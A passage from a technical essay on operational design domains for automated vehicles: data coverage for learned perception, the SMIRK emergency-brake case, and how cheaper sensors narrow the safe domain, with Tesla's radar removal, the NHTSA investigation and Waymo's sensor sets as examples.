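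These problems call for requirements that start from the behaviour of the whole vehicle. *The missing link* (2021) uses physics and simulation to analyse a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h. The shortest dangerous interruption in braking lasts 0.48 seconds and begins 19.65 metres away. This corresponds to the five misses after tracking is lost in the earlier example of a stopped car. Nine misses come before the loss, so the detector has to avoid runs of 14. A requirement on single images would have been stricter than necessary for isolated misses and would not have controlled long runs.

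Separate limits can also be too strict. At 50 km/h, the shuttle needs to detect pedestrians at 31 metres if it reacts in 0.5 seconds, but only at 28 metres if it reacts in 0.28 seconds. For aircraft that have to detect one another, *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) searches for all combinations of field of view and detection performance that together keep the collision risk acceptable, instead of fixing a minimum for each.

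Despite this objection, the intersection is still useful as a first estimate of the ODD, but engineers have to test the assembled system within it. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, which builds a farm machine's ODD from a separate part for each of its processes, treats the ODD as verified only when engineers can find no further scenario that would require a change. Whether they find one depends on where they look, and the best places to start are those where several components are close to their limits at the same time. For the shuttle, one such place is a wide street in light rain after dark, at 47 km/h, where detection has no margin left and localisation has only 3 km/h. In the old town at 35 km/h, detection still has a margin of 12 km/h.

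## How training data limits the domain of a learned component

Engineers can intersect the regions of several components only if they know where each component meets its requirement. The supplier's data sheet for the shuttle's brakes gives a temperature range and the force the brakes deliver within it. The pedestrian detector has no comparable sheet. Abrecht and colleagues observe that a neural network's properties emerge after training and are not specified beforehand. Engineers therefore have to infer the detector's limits from its training data and test results.

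### Named, recorded and tested conditions

An ODD is supported by evidence only if tests have shown adequate performance in every condition it names. It is not enough for those conditions to be represented in the training and test data.

If the shuttle's ODD permits drizzle at dusk but nobody has recorded any, the condition is in N alone. If the developers bought a dataset from a snowier town, snow is in D alone. If they recorded hundreds of wet evenings and found that the detector missed too many people, those evenings are in N and D but not in P. A model may also work in conditions missing from its training data, but P includes those conditions only if someone has tested the model in them, because its performance is otherwise unknown.

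A test result also means little if the test recordings resemble the training recordings too closely. Abrecht and colleagues warn against splitting nearly identical images from one sequence, or recordings from the same part of a city, between the training and test sets. Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, avoids this by assigning each city to only one set. If all the shuttle's wet-evening recordings came from a single night, a good test score might mainly reflect the model's familiarity with the street as it looked that night.

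### Light rain at night

Suppose the shuttle's developers have 2,000 recordings of 20 seconds each. The table sorts them by illuminance and rain rate (illustrative figures).

| | Dry | Light rain (below 2.5 mm/h) | Heavier rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day (400 lux or more) | 1,180 | 150 | 70 | 1,400 |
| Twilight (20 to 400 lux) | 190 | 9 | 1 | 200 |
| Night (below 20 lux) | 380 | 4 | 16 | 400 |
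| Total | 1,750 | 163 | 87 | 2,000 |

Only four recordings in this dataset are from light rain at night, although a summary could truthfully list 400 at night and 250 in rain. There are more from heavier rain at night because the crew went out on two stormy nights, expecting those to be the hardest test. By Patel and Jung's formula, four recordings without an error show only that the error rate is below about 60%. Showing that it is below 10% takes 36 error-free recordings, and showing that it is below 1% takes 368.

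The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to show that their data are both complete and representative. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain the difference. Data are complete if they include the relevant combinations of conditions, and representative if they follow the distribution prescribed for the ODD. One of their measures of representativeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

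D = sum over bins x of T(x) × ln( T(x) / Q(x) )

where T(x) is the share of operation expected in bin x and Q(x) is the share of the data found there. The result is zero if the two distributions match. Stefani and colleagues suggest treating values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a failure, though EASA sets no thresholds.

Data can fill a range and still be very unevenly spread within it, as a test on simulated encounters between aircraft showed. The recorded differences in altitude spanned 93% of the permitted range and filled 90% of its bins, but their divergence from the target distribution was 1.04. Most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target spread over 2,800 feet in each direction. This assessment depends on the choice of target and measure, since the target was an expert assumption and the same data scored "good" on a second measure, Cramér's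 V.

The shuttle's dataset instead has too few recordings of light rain in twilight or darkness. Suppose 30% of the year's service hours are in twilight or darkness and 8% have light rain. The dataset has the same shares, so each attribute looks representative by itself. If light rain is as common in twilight or darkness as by day, 2.4% of the recordings, or 48, should have both, but only 13 do. Stefani and colleagues check one parameter at a time and leave combinations to a separate test of completeness. If that test required only one recording per combination, the shuttle's dataset would pass both checks.

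*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes adding statistics to an ODD's list of contents, so that developers can compare them with those of the training data. This could reveal the shortage if the statistics covered combinations of conditions. However, even a proportional dataset would have only 48 recordings of light rain in poor light, far fewer than 368. Abrecht and colleagues note that proportional sampling does not suit some purposes, such as measuring the influence of one condition. The shuttle's team needs a representative dataset to estimate overall risk, plus extra recordings of drizzle after dark.

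The team also has to estimate the target distribution, since the shuttle has not yet run a full year in the town. To account for this kind of uncertainty, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, express representativeness as an interval instead of a single number. Sorting old recordings by weather adds another uncertainty. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026), which describes how to plan recordings for perception datasets, considers adding weather data from an online service but warns that they may be less accurate than information from the dataset itself. An hourly figure for the whole town could lead the team to label a recording "dry" when a shower was wetting the lens.

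### From words to pixels

Lux and millimetres per hour describe the street, but the detector receives only pixel values. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish the ODD distribution, which people describe in terms such as weather, road features and traffic, from the distribution of sensor data. In simplified form,

p(image) = sum over conditions c of p(image | c, camera) × p(c)

where p(c) is how often each condition occurs. A new camera changes the first factor and leaves p(c) untouched. The ODD still reads the same, but the model receives different images. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* classes this as covariate shift, a change in the inputs while the correct answer for any given input is assumed to stay the same.

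Embacher, Holtz and colleagues isolated this effect in a driving simulator (*Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, 2025). They mounted two sets of six virtual cameras on the same vehicle and recorded the same traffic and streets in the same light with both. One set was placed as on an SUV and the other as on a small car, 50 cm lower and closer together. All the cameras had the same resolution and focal length.

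Six detectors trained on one set and tested on the other scored an average of 19.6 points lower in mean average precision, a standard accuracy score out of 100, than detectors trained and tested on the same set. The loss was similar in both directions, so neither position was simply worse for training. It varied with the model's architecture, from about 7 points for BEVFormer to 37 for StreamPETR. When detectors trained on the SUV's images ran on the small car's, their average error in locating objects also grew by 34 cm.

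Changing a camera's settings can be enough to shift the distribution of its images. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) describes ImageNet-ES, a dataset made by varying the sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture of a physical camera to produce such shifts. At dusk, the shuttle's images shift both because the light fades and because the camera automatically changes its gain and exposure. Studies comparing day and night usually measure the two effects together. For example, in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a detector trained on daytime driving scenes performed much worse at night.

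A test result therefore applies to a particular camera, mounting and set of image-processing settings. If a mechanic moved the shuttle's camera up by 50 cm, the engineers could no longer assume that conditions previously in P were still in P, even though the ODD had not changed. The engineers might not have to record everything again. Embacher and colleagues used a learned model of each scene to redraw the SUV's images from the small car's viewpoint, and training on the redrawn images cut the average loss on the small car from 18.5 to 7.8 points. They left bad weather and real recordings to future work. Abrecht and colleagues say that a careful mixture of sensors and mounting positions in the training data can help a model handle such changes.

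### SMIRK, a small domain with a full safety case

SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake built by Borg and colleagues, is a rare case in which the ODD, the data and the test results are all public. The team deliberately chose ideal conditions, so that a complete safety case would be feasible:

- a single-lane rural road with clear markings and no other traffic;
- a top speed of 70 km/h;
- at most one pedestrian, standing still or moving in a straight line at less than 15 km/h;
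- clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, and no dirt on the sensors.

The team derived data requirements from this ODD and the safety requirements under four headings: relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. Relevant data had to come from a camera positioned as it would be on the car, which addresses the problem Embacher and colleagues measured. Complete data had to show pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres and at every pace from standing to running. The balance requirements covered age and gender, among other things, and one accuracy requirement was that no marked box could be more than 10% too large in any dimension.

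Scripts in the simulator then generated 4,928 scenarios with eight human figures, plus 100 with simple shapes such as cones and spheres. This let the team match the data closely to the ODD, but it removed much of the variety of a real road. Nothing appeared in the background unless a script put it there, and Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the model could learn about anything other than pedestrians.

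SMIRK has two learned parts. When its radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a YOLO model looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it detects one, an autoencoder checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. The autoencoder is a network that compresses an image by about 97% and then tries to reconstruct it. It learned to do this on the training images, so it should reconstruct similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the detection and does not brake.

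Separate engineers tested both parts on 208,884 images that the developers had not used.

| | Requirement | YOLO model alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 1,000 images within 80 m | at most 1 | 2.1 | 0.15 |

The autoencoder brought false detections below the limit but made misses almost eighteen times as common. It runs only after the YOLO model has reported a pedestrian, so it can help prevent the shuttle from braking for a traffic cone but cannot catch the silent failures, in which the YOLO model fails to detect a person.

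The training data contained two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. The team kept a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker for the final test. Over all distances, the autoencoder added 2,762 misses, and 2,546 of them were in the group of male pedestrians, whose only adult was the construction worker. He was inside the ODD but unlike anyone in the training data, which probably explains the rejections. A detector for unfamiliar input follows the boundary of the training data, which can lie well inside the ODD.

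The model's training data contained no children, but SMIRK still detected children in 99.4% of the test images within 80 metres, even with the autoencoder running. Missing training data for a condition is therefore a reason to test that condition, but it doesn't prove that the model will fail in it.

An earlier version of the autoencoder took the whole image as input. It showed promise in detecting nightfall and heavy fog, both outside SMIRK's ODD, but could not distinguish pedestrians from simple shapes because these objects took up too little of the image. The team therefore switched to using the area around the detected object. The abandoned version might have been more useful for the shuttle. Borg and colleagues expect later designs to combine several views of the image.

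In 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian, SMIRK braked every time and avoided 23 collisions. In the two collisions that occurred, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. The results support the ODD as written but provide no evidence about dusk or rain, which the team had excluded from the start.

### Building an ODD from recordings

Engineers can also derive the ODD from recorded data. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, from the German Aerospace Center, presents a way to do this without assuming that the domain is a box or any other fixed shape.

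Each recorded condition becomes a point with one coordinate per attribute, such as illuminance and rain rate. The method first merges repeated measurements of the same condition, so driving the same dry street a hundred times does not enlarge the domain. It then gives every remaining point i an affinity function, which is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance:

αᵢ(x) = exp( −½ × sum over attributes k of (x_k − x_ik)² / w_ik )

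Here x is the condition in question, and w_ik sets how far the point's influence reaches along attribute k. Points with close neighbours get a wide reach, and isolated points a narrow one. The affinities combine as

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

A condition x belongs to the ODD if α(x) is at least a threshold ζ. Suppose a drizzly evening has affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two recordings, and negligible affinity to the rest. Then α is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If ζ is 0.9, the evening is outside the ODD. A third recording with an affinity of 0.6 would raise α to 0.92 and bring the evening inside.

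To set the threshold ζ, engineers hold back some recordings from within the domain and decide what share of such conditions they will accept excluding by mistake, for example 10%. They then choose ζ so that a new condition from the same source has at most that chance of falling below it. This limits wrongful exclusions, but not the inclusion of dangerous conditions.

The method uses samples that engineers already know to be outside the ODD, such as fog for the shuttle. Each sample's affinity must not exceed a limit ξ, which must be lower than ζ. The algorithm finds the outside sample with the highest affinity, identifies the recording that contributes most to it, and shrinks that recording's reach by a fixed factor. It repeats this until every outside sample is at or below ξ. The paper proves that the process always ends. It also warns that unsafe regions containing no outside sample may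 stay inside the ODD, so experts still have to state their own exclusions.

The researchers tested the method on two prototype systems that advise pilots on how to avoid another aircraft, one by climbing or descending and the other by turning. They used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one, and compared the derived domains with known operational design domains (ODDs). At every threshold, more than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the known ODD. If it had accepted every test condition, the figures would have been 79% for the vertical system and 74% for the horizontal one. But with the threshold set for 10% wrongful exclusions, the method accepted only 59% of the conditions inside the vertical system's ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal system's, because the recorded states didn't cover large parts of either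 ODD.

In another experiment, part of the vertical system's domain was removed and the 62,192 recorded states in that part were marked as outside. The algorithm needed 4,389 steps and changed the reach of 235 of 20,000 points. In a related comparison, the smallest convex shape around the remaining data wrongly accepted 55% of new points from an excluded region. The kernel method accepted 4.2% of these points without outside samples and 0.55% with them.

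These are good results for a method meant to avoid filling gaps between recordings. Applied to the shuttle, the method would probably leave out most light rain at night because there are only four recordings of it, while a box drawn around all 2,000 recordings would include it. However, the aviation systems have only a handful of numerical inputs. In a synthetic test with sparse data in five dimensions, the overlap between the derived and true domains at a fixed threshold was at most 3% with the default reach, but up to 59% with another setting. An ODD for a street has many more than five attributes, so the choice of setting could matter a great deal.

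### Tracing data in both directions

Rabe (2026), in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, starts from a written ODD and turns it into scenarios. Each scenario combines the possible movements of the vehicle and of other road users with an environment, such as a city street with at least 500 lux. Logical rules remove implausible combinations, such as a car crossing a motorway. Rabe then links each scenario to the recordings that match it. If supp(s) is the set of recordings linked to scenario s, two of the proposed checks can take this form:

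- completeness: supp(s) contains at least one recording for every s;
- sufficient support: supp(s) contains at least m recordings for every s.

A third check compares the distribution of the recordings with that of the ODD. If "light rain at night" were a scenario, the shuttle's four recordings of it would pass the completeness check but, with m set to 36, fail the check for sufficient support. The proposal would help the shuttle mainly through the support check, and only if someone defines the scenario narrowly enough. If the ODD only had separate scenarios for "night" and "rain", the checks would not reveal the shortage of recordings that combine the two.

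The links let someone who questions a line of the ODD look up the recordings behind it, and let someone who finds a faulty recording see which scenarios depend on it. *What Did I Learn?* (2025), a paper on learned route planners, describes a similar pair of measures from earlier research, one for how much of the ODD the recordings cover and one for how much of the recorded data fits the catalogue of scenarios. A low score on the second suggests that the catalogue is missing situations that occur on the road.

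In the last step of Rabe's process, developers add recordings where support is missing and discard those not needed for the ODD. They should probably keep the discarded recordings elsewhere, because the kernel method needs samples from outside the domain, and so do engineers testing whether a vehicle detects that it has left its ODD. The proposal comes from a doctoral project, and tests on three public driving datasets are still planned, so there is no evidence yet that training on the reduced data preserves a model's performance.

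### When recorded conditions are unsafe

The main objection to both methods is that a condition can be recorded without being safe. Both compare N with D, but safety depends on P. A test shuttle with a safety driver could complete 500 drizzly evenings while its detector missed pedestrians on many of them. The kernel method would still count those evenings as strong support for including drizzle, and Rabe's checks would find plenty of recordings.

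*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* accepts the objection, acknowledging that the method finds the conditions for which recordings are plentiful and that unsafe conditions stay inside the ODD if they appear in the data. It replies that the result is one piece of evidence in a wider safety case, and that engineers have to establish safety within the domain separately, for instance under ISO 21448. This is reasonable, but the aviation test therefore measured agreement with a known ODD, not whether the systems gave good advice within it.

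Rabe does not discuss the objection directly, but the proposal partly answers it, because developers can use the links to divide test data by scenario and examine the model's performance in each. Rabe also plans to connect the scenarios to the safety case. Borg and colleagues already report SMIRK's results separately for groups such as children and partly hidden pedestrians, which reveals the problem with the construction worker.

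The shuttle's engineers could also feed test results into the kernel method. They would label conditions in which the detector met its requirement as inside samples, and conditions in which it failed as outside samples. The derived domain would then approximate P instead of D. However, one encounter does not show whether a condition is safe. At the same illuminance and rain rate, the detector may find a person in a white coat and miss one in a black coat, so the same point would have to be both inside and outside. The engineers would have to label each condition by its failure rate, and for a limit of 1% that again takes at least 368 independent recordings per condition.

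## Why choosing components by cost narrows the domain

The shuttle's test results apply to one model of camera. If the manufacturer switches to a cheaper one, the written ODD stays the same until someone repeats the tests and revises it. The argument that this leads to silent failures has three premises:

1. A cheaper component usually meets its requirement in fewer conditions.
2. Removing a second type of sensor also removes a comparison that could reveal an error.
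3. Organisations seldom cut the intended use to match the cheaper design.

If the first two are true, the ODD should shrink. If the third is also true, people will often leave the ODD unchanged, and the system will keep operating in conditions it can no longer handle. It will fail silently wherever it has no working alert.

The first step can be put in terms of regions. If the cheaper component performs no better than the old one in any condition, its region lies inside the old region. The intersection with the other components' regions can then only shrink or stay the same. The danger lies in the gap

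G = { c : c is in the written ODD but not in the new intersection }

which contains the conditions that the document still permits and the system can no longer handle.

The word "usually" is needed because prices fall as technology improves. A camera bought today may be both cheaper and better than one bought five years ago, so the premise is most plausible for components on sale at the same time.

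### A cheaper camera for the shuttle

Suppose the manufacturer can save €300 per shuttle by using a camera with a smaller lens and a noisier image sensor. (All the shuttle's figures are illustrative.) By day, the new camera detects pedestrians at more than 31 metres, as the old one did. In light rain after dark, it detects them reliably at 18 metres instead of 28. By the stopping-distance formula, the highest speed at which the shuttle can stop in time for a pedestrian in those conditions falls from about 47 to 37 km/h.

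| Place and conditions | Permitted speed, old camera | Permitted speed, cheaper camera |
|---|---|---|
| Wide street, dry day | 50 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Wide street, light rain after dark | 47 km/h | 37 km/h |
| Old town, light rain after dark | 35 km/h | 35 km/h |

In the old town, localisation already limits the shuttle to 35 km/h, so the new camera makes no difference. The two cameras would appear equivalent in an acceptance test run there or on any dry afternoon.

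The engineers can lower the speed ceiling or exclude wet evenings from the ODD. The lower ceiling adds about a minute to every 3 km of wide street. Exclusion removes about 2.4% of service hours, or 140 hours a year, when light rain coincides with twilight or darkness. If each hour brings in €30 in fares, the service loses €4,200 a year per shuttle to save €300 once. Slowing down is clearly better, but the shuttle then has to recognise light rain in the dark, and the cost of sensors for that may use up part of the saving.

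If nobody revises the ODD, the shuttle keeps driving at up to 47 km/h. When it detects a pedestrian at 18 metres, it brakes but is still moving at about 32 km/h when it reaches them. Suppose the old camera detected 99.9% of pedestrians by the 28-metre mark and the new one detects 90%. Out of 10,000 encounters in all weathers, about 240 happen in light rain after dark. On average, the old camera would detect a pedestrian too late in 0.24 of these, and the new one in 24. The new camera raises no alert because it is working as built.

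One reason to expect this mistake is that the saving from a cheaper camera often appears in the purchasing department's budget, while the loss from slower service appears in the operator's. The absence of function developers that Heyn and colleagues reported makes this worse, because the people who know how the new camera performs in rain may have no say in the ODD. Both points support the third premise, but they do not establish how often it is true.

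### What a second sensor reveals

A second type of sensor can turn a silent failure into a detected one. Suppose in light rain the shuttle's camera misses 5% of pedestrians and a lidar misses 10%, independently of each other. If the shuttle slows down whenever the two disagree, it fails to react only when both miss, which happens in 0.5% of encounters, compared with 5% for the camera alone.

Silent failures are ten times as common without the lidar. A team that compared only the camera's detection rates before and after the change would find no difference, because the camera is the same in both designs.

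The benefit is smaller if rain on the housing affects both sensors, and the lidar's errors also slow the shuttle unnecessarily. Still, a vehicle with only cameras has to use the image itself to check whether the image is good enough, and a dim or washed-out image may show little sign of what is missing.

### Processors with no room for a monitor

The same argument applies to the computer. Suppose the shuttle's camera delivers ten images a second, which leaves 100 milliseconds to process each one. The pedestrian detector takes 60 milliseconds and a monitor that looks for unfamiliar images takes 30, so both finish in time. On a cheaper processor, both take 50% longer. The detector still finishes in time, at 90 milliseconds, but the monitor now needs 45 milliseconds and can't finish in the remaining 10.

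The team could spread the monitor's work over five images, so that it checks one image every half second. At 47 km/h, the shuttle would cover 6.5 metres between checks. The team could also halve the resolution of the images so that both programs run faster. A pedestrian at 14 metres would then fill only as many pixels as one at 28 metres did before. If the detector still needs the same number of pixels, the speed ceiling drops to about 32 km/h.

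Designers may be tempted to leave out the monitor because the detector still meets its accuracy and speed requirements without it. Leaving it out changes only a(c), the probability of a timely alert, which no test of the detector measures. The monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* caught nearly all the silent failures in its simulated runs, so a system without one can miss many failures that a monitor would catch.

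There is little public evidence about how often choosing components by cost narrows the domain of production vehicles. NHTSA has asked Tesla which of its hardware versions can run a newer software method for coping with glare, and how the method's capability differs between them. Hardware may limit such software, but NHTSA's question is not evidence that it does.

### Tesla's move to cameras alone

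In May 2021, Tesla stopped fitting radar to the Model 3 and Model Y cars it was already mass-producing for North America. According to Motor Authority, it did the same with the Model S and Model X in mid-February 2022.

Tesla at first restricted some features in its cars without radar. HotHardware's *Tesla Model 3, Model Y Ditch Radar To Adopt Camera-Based 'Tesla Vision'* lists a top speed of 75 mph for Autosteer, the lane-steering feature, and a longer minimum following distance. Two other features might be switched off at delivery. Tesla said it would start restoring the features through software updates within weeks, and Autosteer's top speed was 80 mph by the time the Model S and Model X lost their radar. The Drive reports that NHTSA and other organisations withdrew safety endorsements from the cars without radar.

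The restrictions on speed and following distance were a counterexample to the third premise, at least for a while, because Tesla limited use to match the hardware. But a car constantly measures its speed and following distance, and neither restriction kept the cars out of glare, fog or dust.

Tesla gave reasons other than cost for phasing out radar. In April 2021, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that cameras deliver several orders of magnitude more data per second than radar, and that radar had to add enough useful signal to justify the complexity of integrating it. Engadget's *Tesla starts phasing out radar sensors in favor of vision-only Autopilot* quotes the posts. In August 2025, Teslarati reports, Musk gave safety as the reason, writing that "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention". He meant that when a car's sensors disagree, it cannot determine which to rely on.

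HotHardware, an outside commentator, plausibly inferred that dropping the radar and its supporting hardware would lower Tesla's cost per car. Integrating a sensor also takes engineering time. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* summarises a Washington Post investigation in which former employees described failed attempts to talk Musk out of removing the radar. Nearly a dozen people, including former employees, test drivers and safety officials, told the newspaper that crashes and near misses increased after the radar was removed. Some spoke anonymously, and an impression of an increase is weaker evidence than a crash rate.

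If cars without radar can handle fewer conditions, their ODD should shrink, whether Tesla removed radar to save money, simplify the software or prevent conflicts between sensors.

### The investigation into reduced visibility

The US investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD) is mainly about the degradation detection that Tesla added when it removed radar. It covers both FSD Beta and FSD Supervised.

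| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Tesla begins the change to cameras alone and sends degradation detection to new and existing cars |
| 28 November 2023 | A car using FSD is in a fatal crash in reduced visibility |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla files its report of that crash |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla begins developing an update to degradation detection |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, after reports of four crashes |
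| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis, EA26002 |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 requests for information |
| 6 August 2026 | NHTSA gives Tesla more time for eight of the answers |

By March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine crashes in which alerts came late or not at all. It learned of seven from the press or from the crash reports that companies must file, and of two from Tesla. One person died and one was injured. Tesla's responses also revealed more crashes of the same kind, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

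Tesla estimated that its update might have affected three of the nine crashes, which implies that it would probably have made no difference to the other six. NHTSA is concerned about degradation detection "both as originally deployed and later updated". In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. In 2024, Tesla had also changed its alert for degraded vision from red to yellow and removed the chime.

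The upgrade extended the investigation from about 2.4 million cars to 3.2 million and added six recent incidents. It could eventually lead NHTSA to seek a recall, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Intensified US Safety Probe Over 'Full-Self Driving'* (2026).

One of the answers Tesla put off concerns an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of a system without radar. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gives the new deadline as 23 September 2026. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that NHTSA had closed the case or that Tesla had announced a recall over it.

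### Would radar have prevented the crashes?

Tesla removed a sensor that glare does not affect and replaced the comparison between that sensor and the cameras with software that relies on the cameras. The range of conditions in which the system was used did not narrow accordingly. NHTSA's letter quotes a post by Musk that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". He was replying to someone who had written that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

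However, the documents do not establish that removing radar caused the crashes. They give no crash rate for similar cars with radar and no mileage in glare or fog. The nine crashes also cannot be used to estimate how often the alerts come in time. When an alert comes in time and the driver takes over, there is usually no crash to report, so crash reports will contain mostly late or missing alerts even if the software usually works.

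Radar would probably have helped in at least some of the additional crashes, because a vehicle ahead is the kind of object it detects best. But many driver-assistance systems ignore radar echoes from stationary objects to avoid braking for signs and bridges, so a system with radar might still not have reacted to a stopped car.

FSD's design also includes a human driver, who can sometimes notice glare when the software does not. Tesla has since removed that protection in the Cybercab. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that a small number of these cars, which have no steering wheel or pedals, began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, written while the Cybercab was still in development, describes it as having eight cameras and no lidar or radar. NHTSA's audit covers the car's certification, not its performance in poor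 visibility. But if a Cybercab had the same weakness, alerting the passenger would be useless, and the car would have to slow down or stop by itself.

### Can better software make up for a cheaper sensor?

The range of conditions a component can handle depends on both its sensor and its model, so better software can widen it. Tesla raised Autosteer's limit from 75 to 80 mph without adding a sensor. AAA's pedestrian-braking tests also support this objection. The Model 3 hit the dummy in every night run in 2019, when it still had radar, but in only one of five in 2025, presumably without it. Many other things changed in those six years, but a car without radar can do better at night than its predecessor with radar. The tests did not include glare or rain.

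Better software could also raise the shuttle's speed ceiling. Suppose a new model increases the cheaper camera's detection distance in light rain after dark from 18 to 24 metres. The ceiling would rise from 37 to 43 km/h, recovering more than half of the loss. But the manufacturer could use the same model with the better camera. If that combination reached 33 metres, the shuttle could drive at its full 50 km/h. A fair comparison uses the same software on both cameras, and the cheaper one would still have the narrower domain.

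Software also can't recover what the sensor never recorded. A pixel saturates above a certain amount of light. If the limit is 10,000 units, a coat at 12,000 and a wall at 15,000 both read 10,000, and no later processing can separate them. Tesla said in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon-counting", which it claims eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. The name suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw counts, which could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards, as long as the pixels have not saturated. In July 2025 the company gave NHTSA a presentation on the method. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asked the agency to keep the marked information in the presentation secret, which makes the claim hard for outsiders to assess.

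Another investigation, into Tesla cars that slowed down for no apparent reason, ended better for the company. NHTSA closed it after four years, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). This is reassuring about false alarms but provides little evidence about missed objects. Developers can often reduce false alarms by making a system less sensitive, which increases misses, so the two investigations have to be read separately.

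### When sensors disagree

Musk's point about conflicting sensors has some merit. If the shuttle's camera causes one false stop per 1,000 km and a poor radar causes five, a rule that brakes for either produces about six. Passengers would complain, and cars behind might run into the shuttle. Engineers may then reduce the radar's influence until it contributes almost nothing, and then removing it loses little. The research on Openpilot also found that combining a camera and a radar badly can cause crashes.

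But in one of those crashes, the rule for settling disagreements between the camera and the radar was at fault, because it discarded a correct radar reading. Removing the radar would have ended the disagreement without correcting the camera's error.

A disagreement between sensors is also useful before anyone knows which one is right. The shuttle can slow down and wait for more images, which delays it by a few seconds. This works less well on a motorway, where sudden braking is dangerous, so the objection is stronger for fast cars than for a town shuttle.

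Other companies have reached the opposite conclusion to Musk's. According to Teslarati, Uber's chief executive told an interviewer that all of the company's self-driving partners combine cameras, radar and lidar. The executive called this the right solution but acknowledged that it could prove wrong. Electrek (2025) also disputed Musk's claim, noting that Tesla had not delivered on its self-driving promises.

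Musk cited the driverless taxi company Waymo as evidence, saying its vehicles could not drive on highways because of conflicts between sensors. By February 2026, Waymo (2026) was reporting "an expanding network of freeways". In November, California regulators barred its fleet from the state's freeways after a series of safety incidents, according to a local outlet, Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). The ban alone does not show that sensors disagreed.

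### Wider use and more data

A cheaper system can do more good in total because more people can afford it. Suppose an expensive braking system prevents 60% of pedestrian collisions and is on 10% of cars, while a cheap one prevents 40% and is on half of them. If collisions are spread evenly over all cars, the expensive system prevents 6% of all pedestrian collisions and the cheap one prevents 20%. This is a strong argument for using the cheap sensor for emergency braking in a car with an attentive driver. It is weaker for the shuttle, where nobody else will brake if the system misses a pedestrian. The argument doesn't justify keeping the wider ODD in either case.

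More vehicles also produce more data. If the town has 60 evenings a year with light rain after dark, and each counts as one recording, the shuttle's team needs about six years to collect the 368 recordings required for a 1% limit. Shuttles in ten such towns could collect them in just over seven months.

Tesla has this advantage on a large scale. In a post that NHTSA quotes, the company said that its fleet drives half a million miles every three and a half minutes, or about 206 million miles a day. Waymo had driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles in total by February 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Tesla's covers its whole fleet, including cars with a person at the wheel. Still, Tesla's cars must encounter far more unusual situations than Waymo's.

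Yet NHTSA describes glare, fog and airborne dust, the conditions in its investigation, as relatively common, so a lack of encounters probably doesn't explain the late alerts. Driving more miles reveals misses only if something records what the cameras failed to detect, and a fleet with only cameras has no second sensor to provide that record. Limits in Tesla's crash data and labelling also make misses harder to find.

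Large mileage totals have also led to disputes about safety claims. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and complained that Tesla appeared to have promoted FSD with misleading and incomplete statistics. The letter is a politician's criticism, not a finding by the regulator.

### Waymo's smaller set of sensors

Waymo's latest vehicles are a useful test of the cost argument because they have fewer sensors than the previous generation, yet the company says they can handle more weather. The table lists the sensor counts from Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver* alongside those for Tesla.

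| System | Cameras | Lidars | Radars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 5th generation | 29 | 5 | 6 |
| Waymo, 6th generation | 13 | 4 | 6 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Y for North America, before May 2021 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Y for North America, from May 2021 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Waymo removed 17 of 40 sensors. Waymo (2024) said the new set cost significantly less, but gave no price. Its older vehicles already operated in extreme heat, fog, rain and hail, and the company designed the new ones for freezing temperatures as well. In October 2025, it was still validating them in snow (Waymo, *Creating an all-weather Driver*, 2025). When the new system began operating without drivers in February 2026, Waymo said that it could expand to places with extreme winter weather.

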